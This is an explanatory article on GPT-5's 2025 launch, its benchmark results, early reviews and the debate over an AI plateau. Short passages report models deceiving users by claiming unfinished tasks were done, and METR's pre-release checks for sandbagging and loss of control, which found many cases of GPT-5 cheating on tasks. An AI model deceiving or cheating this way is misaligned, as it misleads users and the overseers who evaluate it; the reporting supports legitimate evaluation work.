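# GPT-5's August 2025 launch and the claim that AI progress was slowing

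## Why so much was expected of GPT-5

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. Its test scores were at or near the top of the field, but many reviewers, journalists and users called it a disappointment, and some took it as proof that AI progress had stalled. Others thought that a faulty launch had hidden a good model, or that most of the gains had already reached the public in earlier releases. Still others thought that GPT-5 was on the long-run trend and looked weak only compared with forecasts of very fast progress. All of them were judging the model against expectations that came from how OpenAI had built and numbered its earlier models.

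### How developers build and measure a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train one in two stages. During pretraining, traditionally much the larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and its billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) shift slightly with each error. Post-training then makes the model usable. For GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and the pretrained model scored as well on multiple-choice questions, on average, as the finished one.

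Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run. Developers care about it because of scaling laws, which Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, described as empirical observations rather than anything like laws of physics. OpenAI's engineers relied on one for GPT-4. They trained small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

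L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, L is the loss (a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen) and c is a floor that extra compute does not remove. Since b is negative, every tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. With this curve the engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately, soon after the run had started. The formula also explains why people in the field talk about compute in multiples of ten and a hundred, since adding a fixed amount buys less and less. A lower loss does not translate neatly into a more useful model, though. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems but wrote that certain capabilities remained hard to predict.

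Most comparisons between models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Once the best models score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation, a benchmark can no longer measure further improvement. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI noted that leading models did so well on two standard mathematics benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguished them.

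METR, a research group that tests AI systems, proposed a measure with a higher ceiling. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks that took from one second to 30 hours, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the best models' horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

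The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error for individual figures at a factor of about two in each direction, and has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's number. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

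### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 taught people to expect

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion, and OpenAI built it by much the same method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. It also wrote news articles that human evaluators had difficulty distinguishing from real ones. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to learn from examples. Participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models (*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and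 Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, 2021).

GPT-4 seemed to bear them out. OpenAI compared it with GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, and the differences were easy to grasp. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% of test takers, and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. On the American AP Calculus exam, the grade rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. GPT-4 could also take images as input. But the improvement was uneven. In a blind comparison on 5,214 user prompts, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's only 70.2% of the time, and GPT-4 solved just 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode.

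Except for GPT-5, each new whole-number GPT generation has typically used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That figure relies on outside estimates because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, or a million times the compute of GPT-2's entire training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a compatible explanation of the company's naming. When asked why GPT-4.5 was not called GPT-5, he said that the model was one order of magnitude further along and that its gains matched what OpenAI would expect from a half step, The Decoder reported.

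Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged people to extrapolate from earlier models. Thompson (2024), who keeps a running log of statements about OpenAI's models, records Altman arguing in May 2023 that the predictability of training suggested "something close to a natural law", and that GPT-5, 6 and 7 would continue GPT-4's trajectory. In January 2024 Altman told Korean media that GPT-2 had been very bad, that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been pretty bad, and that GPT-5 would be okay. That March he said there were no limits to the GPT approach, given enough computing power. But Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had predicted in October 2023 that the next version would not be much better than GPT-4.

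### Twenty-nine months

Rumours about GPT-5 circulated before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to a Morgan Stanley research note from that February, which Thompson reproduces, OpenAI was already training GPT-5 on about 25,000 graphics chips. In late March a start-up founder, Siqi Chen, posted that he had heard the model would finish training in December and that OpenAI expected it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people in every area. Altman told the US Congress in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. In November he told the *Financial Times* that work on it had begun. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, a shorter gap than the one of about 33 months between the GPT-3 paper and GPT-4. The wait felt longer because many people had expected the model in late 2023 or in 2024, and because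 OpenAI kept releasing other things.

GPT-4o came first, on 13 May 2024. This single model handled text, images and sound, and it became the version of ChatGPT that most people knew. But Thompson rated its general ability as equal to or slightly below that of Claude 3 Opus, a rival model from Anthropic.

OpenAI changed its method with its next release, o1, on 12 September 2024. It was the first of the company's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers make such a model by applying reinforcement learning to an ordinary pretrained model, this time rewarding working that leads to correct answers on problems a computer can check. OpenAI found that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each question. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, up from 12% for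 GPT-4o. In competitive programming, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human contestants, while GPT-4 had ranked below the 5th. The largest gains since GPT-4 had therefore come from post-training, in a product without a GPT number.

Meanwhile, the model that was supposed to become GPT-5, known inside OpenAI as Orion, was in trouble. Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* recounted a late 2024 report on Orion by The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, employees thought Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's had been over GPT-3, and that Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4 at coding. When a Reddit user asked Altman in October 2024 why GPT-5 was taking so long, he cited limited computing power and the complexity of the models.

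On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and published test results for a preview version that strongly impressed people across the industry. The same day, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Orion was OpenAI's GPT-5 project, that it had missed its mid-2024 target, and that its training runs cost about half a billion dollars each.

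Altman published a roadmap on 12 February 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without a chain of reasoning. GPT-5 would then combine the GPT and reasoning lines in a single system that reasoned at length when a question needed it. It would include o3, which OpenAI would no longer release separately. Asked about dates, Altman answered "weeks / months". Every earlier whole-number version had come from a bigger pretraining run, but GPT-5 would come from merging two product lines.

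GPT-4.5 followed on 27 February. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called it its "largest and best model for chat yet". TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* reported that some in the industry saw it as a test of whether training with more data and computing power would keep producing better models. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". It had broader factual knowledge than GPT-4o, but early users found it weaker than the reasoning models at mathematics and coding. Developers paid 15 to 30 times as much to use it as they did for GPT-4o.

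Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that GPT-4.5 had been intended as GPT-5, and that the company chose the smaller number because the model never showed an across-the-board jump in ability. Chen, by contrast, said the name was simply based on the amount of compute. The former employees' account seems more likely. Seetharaman had identified the model, then known as Orion, as GPT-5 two months before its release, when nobody outside OpenAI had a "4.5" in the name to explain. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI believed a model had to improve enough to justify the next number, much as the public did.

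On 4 April Altman announced that OpenAI would release o3 on its own after all, and GPT-5 "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* quotes him as saying this was partly because the company could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, almost four months before GPT-5. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) called o3 and the smaller o4-mini "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities".

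### The promises and the leak

Shortly before the August launch, The Information published *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, a long account of the model's development by its reporters Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati. They wrote that the model's troubles pointed to slowing progress across the industry, though researchers believed that advances in reinforcement learning would help. Two people who had worked on o3 told them that most of the gains OpenAI had published in December disappeared when the company turned the preview into a chat model.

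The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarises the rest. GPT-5 was better at programming, mathematics and following complicated instructions, but the improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Orion had stalled because changes to pretraining that worked on small models failed on large ones, and OpenAI was running short of good text from the web. As late as June 2025, according to The Information's sources, OpenAI had no model in development that it considered strong enough to call GPT-5. These were anonymous accounts of internal tests, which readers in early August could not check.

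At the unveiling, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) quotes him calling GPT-5 "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything". His comparison skipped o1 and o3, which came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It was also bolder than what OpenAI had said eleven months earlier, when it reported that o1 beat experts with PhDs on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

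The night before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, with no explanation. Field (2025), in *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, cited one X user who likened the wait to Christmas Eve and another who felt that the image had shifted everyone's expectations. Krietzberg, in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, reported on launch day that Altman had likened the model at a press briefing to the first iPhone with a high-resolution Retina display and called it "very A.G.I.-like".

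The Information wrote afterwards that its readers already knew the jump would be less impressive than past ones, but that OpenAI's executives had still spent the week building up excitement. Most ChatGPT users didn't read The Information and could judge only by the version number. John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, told Krietzberg that a merely better model would disappoint people "given that it's the big version number", and suggested calling it GPT-4.2.

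## How GPT-5 scored and what first reviewers said

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 was the best model the company had released. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives scores for both GPT-5 and o3 on 27 tests, and GPT-5 did better on 26 of them. The exception was a simulation of an airline's customer service, where o3 scored 64.8% and GPT-5 62.6%. But the first reviews were mixed. Many of the improvements were small, or came on tasks that an ordinary ChatGPT user would never try, and on several tests other companies' models matched or beat GPT-5.

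### The launch scores

OpenAI's score tables compare GPT-5 only with the company's earlier models. GPT-5's main rivals that month were Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI. The table below adds their scores where comparable ones exist. The figure for Claude comes from *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. The ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and o3's comes from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*. The remaining rival scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of collected results.

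| Test | What it asks | GPT-5 | o3 | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 94.6% | 88.9% | – |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics problems | 26.3% | 15.8% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 85.7% (GPT-5 pro: 88.4%) | 83.3% | Grok 4: 87%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 85% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many academic fields | 24.8% | 20.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 22% |
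| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real faults in open-source software | 74.9% (on 477 of 500 tasks) | 69.1% | Claude Opus 4.1: 74.5% |
| HealthBench Hard | Realistic health conversations, for which doctors wrote the marking criteria | 46.2% | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles that people can solve without training | 9.9% | 6.5% | Grok 4: 16%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5% |

GPT-5 pro, which scored 88.4% on GPQA, is a version of GPT-5 that spends longer on each question. OpenAI offered it to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan.

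GPT-5's gains over o3 varied widely. On AIME, GPT-5 made about half as many mistakes, but o3 already made so few that the difference was fewer than two problems on a set of 30. On GPQA, the difference was 2.4 points. On FrontierMath, where there was more room for improvement, the score rose by two-thirds. The biggest gains came on tests that matter mainly to developers. On a simulated telecom help desk, where the model has to operate software while a customer also changes things, GPT-5 scored 96.7% and o3 58.2%. On finding one particular request among near-identical ones in a very long text, GPT-5 scored 95.2% and o3 55.0%. GPT-5 also produced 22% less output than o3 on SWE-bench Verified and made 45% fewer calls to outside tools.

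OpenAI ran all the models at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Most questions in ChatGPT went to gpt-5-main, a fast model that does not reason at length. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) judged this model a much smaller leap than the reasoning one, and a fault in the router, which chooses between them, made matters worse on launch day. The table therefore gives scores for a stronger model than the one many people were trying out.

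### Errors and deception

OpenAI emphasised reliability more than it had in the headlines of earlier launches, and the figures here are larger. On anonymised prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic, with web search on, the reasoning model's answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error, and the fast model's were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's. On FActScore, a set of open-ended factual questions answered without web search, the share of false claims fell from 23.5% for o3 to 2.8% for GPT-5.

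But o3 was unusually easy to beat on this measure. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that does not reason at length, had a false-claim rate of 6.7% on FActScore. On both halves of LongFact, a similar test, GPT-4.1's rate was slightly lower than GPT-5's. So part of GPT-5's improvement over o3 came from fixing a fault that GPT-4.1 mostly lacked. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 improved only modestly on o3.

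In conversations typical of ChatGPT's traffic, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. Deception included things like claiming to have finished a task that the model had not. The rates are rough, because OpenAI counted cases with an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning, and it estimated that about a fifth of the monitor's flags were mistaken. OpenAI got a clearer result when it asked both models questions about images but removed the images. o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

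These are real improvements for anyone who relies on the answers, but they are hard to notice in a first session because users don't see the errors a model has stopped making.

### How close the rivals were

OpenAI made its strongest claims about coding, and the main evidence was SWE-benchVerified. Each task gives the model a software project and a description of a fault. The model has to find the cause and write a patch. The patch passes if the project's own tests succeed.

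GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.4 points, or about two tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI had also left out 23 tasks that did not run reliably on its systems, whereas Anthropic by then used all 500. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score on the full set would have been about 71.5%; if it had solved them all, about 76%. Claude's 74.5% lies between the two, and Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, so nobody could tell from these scores which model was better.

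Independent tests did not settle whether GPT-5 or Anthropic's models were better at coding. In launch week Epoch AI ran SWE-bench and got 63% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 59% for GPT-5, though it ran GPT-5 only at medium reasoning effort. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the result unimpressive and expected Anthropic's coding product to stay dominant for a while. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* gave 13 models identical tools and ranked GPT-5 first with 68.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller Anthropic model, with 65.0%. Grok 4 scored 58.6%. GPT-5 took more than five times as long per task as Claude Sonnet 4.

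Much of this disagreement comes from the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model during the test. Vals AI measured o3 at 49.8%, almost 20 points below OpenAI's figure, so GPT-5 led o3 by 19 points in Vals AI's test but by under 6 in OpenAI's. Epoch AI rebuilt its scaffold in February 2026 and now lists GPT-5 at 74%, 15 points higher than in launch week, though a different effort setting may account for some of the rise. That rise is much larger than any gap between GPT-5 and Claude.

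On a harder test, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the two models tied again, at 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude did better on the part that uses companies' private code, which models are least likely to have seen during training, scoring 17.8% to GPT-5's 14.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later described the older benchmark as increasingly contaminated by such exposure and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Passing a benchmark's tests also doesn't mean that a patch is good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the older benchmark reviewed patches from several models, including GPT-5, and would have rejected many that had passed.

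GPT-5 trailed Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test whose puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle. GPT-5 solved 9.9%, more than o3 and the previous Claude Opus model, while Grok 4 solved about 16%. Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 per puzzle, compared with $0.73 for GPT-5. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the two were nearly level, at about 67% for Grok 4 and 65.7% for GPT-5, and GPT-5 cost half as much. The Decoder pointed out that the o3 preview of December 2024 still held the record on that test, at nearly 80%, though it had cost far more to run. OpenAI had highlighted ARC results at earlier launches but did not mention them at this one.

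GPT-5 did best on rankings that combine many kinds of task. On LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, it led several categories by the day after the launch. Wildeford called its edge over Gemini "slight" and doubted that typical voters could still tell a good model from a great one. GPT-5 also came first, ahead of Grok 4 and o3, on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale, GPT-5 scores 150, Grok 4 147 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 145. Epoch AI ranks GPT-5 first among the 136 models it had tracked by then. GPT-5 was probably the best all-round model available in August 2025, but its lead was small enough that someone with a particular task might well have preferred a rival.

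GPT-5 went straight to the top of LMArena when it came out, but a prediction market on which company would lead the leaderboard moved against OpenAI and towards Google. This happened because the market's rules counted a tie as a win for Google and used scores without LMArena's usual correction for the style of an answer. The price therefore did not purely reflect which model traders thought was better. But traders could read those rules before the launch and had still favoured OpenAI, so they must have expected GPT-5 to win by more than it did.

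### METR's measurement

METR tested GPT-5 before its release, mainly to find out whether the model, or a slightly better one, could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. It received access about four weeks before the release and could read the model's full reasoning as well as its answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two further precautions. An AI system searched GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR concluded that this was unlikely, but the search also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that might make the results misleading.

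The time horizon was one product of this work. METR describes a suite of 170 tasks from three collections in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5 that it tested three months later. The first collection covers software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and AI research. The second consists of difficult AI research problems that require a model to run experiments and use its computing power well. The third contains very short programming tasks, which help measure models from before 2023. METR counts an attempt as a failure if the model succeeded only by unambiguously cheating.

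METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of 1 to 4.5 hours. Its estimates at the time were 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous leader, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues give o3 about 1 hour 50 minutes, which would make GPT-5's advance over o3 roughly half as large. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was only 26 minutes.

The range is wide enough to contain both of the older models' figures, but the ranking is more certain than any individual horizon. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and a choice of tasks that raises one model's horizon tends to raise the others' too. For instance, METR found that leaving out seven tasks it considered defective raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%. METR has since enlarged its suite, which is probably why Epoch AI now lists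 3 hours 23 minutes for GPT-5.

GPT-5's chance of success also varied widely among tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, rather than being even on every one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who tried the model on a couple of hard problems could easily have concluded that it was either brilliant or useless.

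### First verdicts

Benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. As Wildeford pointed out, reinforcement learning improves models most on those tasks, so the scores may overstate how well a model does messier work. Opinions from people who used GPT-5 in their own jobs are less systematic, but they cover some of what the scores leave out.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had used GPT-5 for two weeks before the public could. In *GPT-5*, Willison (2025) called it "my new favorite model" and found that it rarely did a task badly, but said it was "not a dramatic departure from what we've had before". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more enthusiastic. Forgash reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* that Mollick marvelled at the model's research, its clever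 writing and how easy it made programming for a novice. Mollick wrote that GPT-5 "just does stuff, often extraordinary stuff, sometimes weird stuff", without being told how.

The same Bloomberg report quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who found the launch "underwhelming". He saw some improvements, but they were "much more marginal than I would've hoped". Other users posted examples of simple mistakes by GPT-5. In one test, it counted three b's in "blueberry", then answered correctly when told to think harder.

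Specialists with demanding work tended to be less enthusiastic. According to Wildeford, the mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in mathematics, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find GPT-5 good at forecasting elections. Both reports are second-hand and date from the first days after launch. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, got access at about 2 a.m. and tested the model for the rest of the night. In IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, Criveti praised its reliability, price and handling of outside tools, but admitted going back to Claude Opus 4.1 when the working day began.

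OpenAI's announcement quoted warmer opinions from companies that build products on its models. The head of the code editor Cursor, for example, called GPT-5 the smartest coding model his team had used. OpenAI chose those quotations, so they count for less. Willison's review is better evidence because he liked the model but still described it as a modest step.

Willison and Giansiracusa hardly disagreed about the size of that step. Willison was pleased to have something more dependable than the models he had been using the month before, while Giansiracusa was comparing GPT-5 with what he had hoped for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, went much further than either and treated the disappointment as evidence about the whole method of building them.

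## The view that AI progress had reached a plateau

Marcus had been making this case long before GPT-5 came out. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he warned that scaling laws were only historical trends. When he wrote in 2024 that his predictions of diminishing returns had come true, Altman replied on X that "there is no wall", according to TIME's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* Six months before the launch, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had already failed to produce AGI.

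After the launch, many more people agreed that AI progress had reached a plateau. Two days later, Marcus (2025) published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, which soon had more than 163,000 views. On 11 August, Michael Rovatsos (2025) of the University of Edinburgh raised the question in *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* The next day, *The New Yorker* ran *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Within days, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) wrote in the *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that people in Silicon Valley were suddenly asking "what if this is as good as it gets?" *New Scientist* said that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown.

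Few of these writers thought progress had stopped altogether. Marcus allowed that GPT-5 might be "a moderate quantitative improvement", and he defined a wall as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." Newport expected "steady but gradual advances". The plateau view was that language models had stalled in the ways that mattered most, or soon would. Its supporters combined several claims, though some could be true and others false: that bigger pretraining runs no longer paid off, that post-training only tuned abilities a model already had, that models failed on problems unlike their training data, that benchmarks overstated how useful models were, and that AGI was not near.

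### Bigger models, smaller gains

Newport's history begins in January 2020, when a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a paper on scaling laws. Many experts then believed that language models above a certain size would simply memorise their training text. Kaplan's team argued that the models would keep improving, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to prove them right. But Orion disappointed OpenAI, and in November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to an "age of wonder and discovery".

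Other companies had similar trouble. xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, reportedly using many times the computing power behind GPT-4, but the model did not clearly beat its competitors. Marcus (2025) added two examples in a *New York Times* essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*. Most people considered Meta's very large Llama 4 a failure, he wrote, and Grok 4 was only moderately better than Grok 2 despite 100 times as much training. Heikkilä and colleagues blamed the shortages of text and computing power that OpenAI had already run into. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, told them that models trained purely on text had entered "a phase of diminishing return".

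This is the best-supported part of the plateau view. The disappointments came from several companies, and Sutskever and LeCun had first-hand knowledge of the work. But scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so a company that gets less for each extra dollar may still be exactly on the curve. Newport describes the law as "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick", which is close to the opposite of its shape. If the exponent b in OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 were −0.05, for example, the part of the loss above the floor would fall to 89% of its original value with ten times the compute, and to 79% with a hundred times.

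Proving that the scaling law had broken would require a large training run whose final loss was higher than the curve predicted. None of these writers reported such a result. The closest evidence was The Information's report that changes to pretraining that worked on small models had failed on large ones. But Newport was right that nobody could promise the law would last. Kaplan's team had written in an appendix that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding" of it.

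Marcus and Newport also disagreed about what GPT-5 was. Marcus told the *Financial Times* that it was the "central icon of the entire approach of scaling to get to AGI", and that it hadn't worked. Newport called it an attempt to refine recent post-trained products and combine them. If Newport was right, the model's reception is very weak evidence about bigger pretraining runs, and Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 supports him. Newport also presents Grok 4 as the model for which xAI turned to post-training, so the hundredfold increase Marcus cited was probably not a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

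### Tuning the car

Newport compared training a language model to making a car, where pretraining builds it and post-training "soups it up". In his account, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car. When bigger pretraining runs stopped producing such large improvements, engineers turned to post-training, which he thought could get a lot more out of a Camry but never turn it into a Ferrari. He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code and that newer models wrote more natural prose. But he found these gains narrow, like those of a software update, whereas GPT-4's leap had been obvious without a bar chart.

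The comparison assumes that later training can't improve a model much beyond the level set by pretraining. That was already false on some tasks, as o1's large gains over GPT-4o in mathematics had shown. Newport could still be right that progress is narrow, and that models might improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while their other abilities barely improve.

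Newport's evidence for that was thin. A popular YouTube reviewer, Mrwhosetheboss, got a better chess game and a better video script from GPT-5 than from older models, but preferred GPT-4o's party invitation and video thumbnail. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies calling the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. A few prompts and one critic's impression of what companies think can't show how broad the gains were. In a blog post with almost the same title as his essay, Newport was more cautious about the consequences. He wrote that generative AI could be "very cool", especially for programming and searching, and that he was disputing the claim that it surpassed people at almost all intellectual tasks.

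Rovatsos drew a similar conclusion from the router. OpenAI had not described any new algorithm or data behind GPT-5's reasoning model, so he speculated that it might just query existing models repeatedly until the results improved. If so, building a router might be an admission that language models "cannot be improved much further" towards AGI. But a company that serves hundreds of millions of people has reason to send easy questions to a cheaper model, whether or not its best model is improving. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, quotes Altman explaining that OpenAI was short of graphics chips and had therefore tried to keep the model cheap to run.

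Rovatsos also wrote that a language model amounts to a "humongous table of stimuli and responses". That could describe any system that turns inputs into outputs, including a very capable one, so it doesn't show where the limits of language models are.

### Problems unlike the training data

Marcus considered a paper from Arizona State University the worst news of that week. In 1998 he had found that neural networks could not reliably extend a general rule beyond the range of their training examples, known as the training distribution. He thought the new paper proved that current models had the same flaw. He said this explained why company after company had failed to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5, and he called that failing "principled." This would be the most important claim in the plateau view if true, because it gives a reason why more of the same training could not work.

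In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles so that they would know exactly what the training data did and didn't contain. The main experiments use two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. A question consists of some letters and a sequence of operations, usually two. The model writes the intermediate result and then the answer, and a program checks both.

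The models got 100% of the puzzles completely right when they had practised the combination of operations involved. When Zhao and colleagues tested them on a new combination of familiar operations, such as moving a letter twice after practising every other pairing, the score fell to 0.01%. It was zero on operations that had never appeared in training, but that result means little, because a person couldn't guess what an unfamiliar operation's symbol meant either.

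On the new combination, the models' written steps were always correct, but their answers were almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models were copying the most similar combination from training. When they trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the reverse order, it got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. The order doesn't affect the final result, so copying the procedure still gave the correct answer. Models trained on four letters also scored zero when tested on three or five.

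The paper also includes a theorem:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected error on the test questions, R_train is the average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest error possible on any question. Δ measures how far apart the two sets of questions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Zhao and colleagues present this bound as the theoretical foundation of their view, but it gives that view little support. It sets an upper limit on error, and once Δ passes one half, that limit is above B, which the error can never exceed anyway. Δ is 1 for a combination that never occurs in training, so the theorem allows the failures but doesn't predict them. The evidence for the view comes from the experiments.

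Those experiments began with a tiny model, which Goedecke, a software engineer, put at about 600,000 parameters in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* GPT-3 had nearly 300,000 times as many. Marcus was wrong to say that the team had found the flaw "even in the latest, greatest models". Goedecke also objected that the puzzles require computation, not reasoning. A reasoning model drops an approach that isn't working and tries another, but letter puzzles don't require that. The researchers also didn't compare their models with people, who tend to do badly outside their own fields too.

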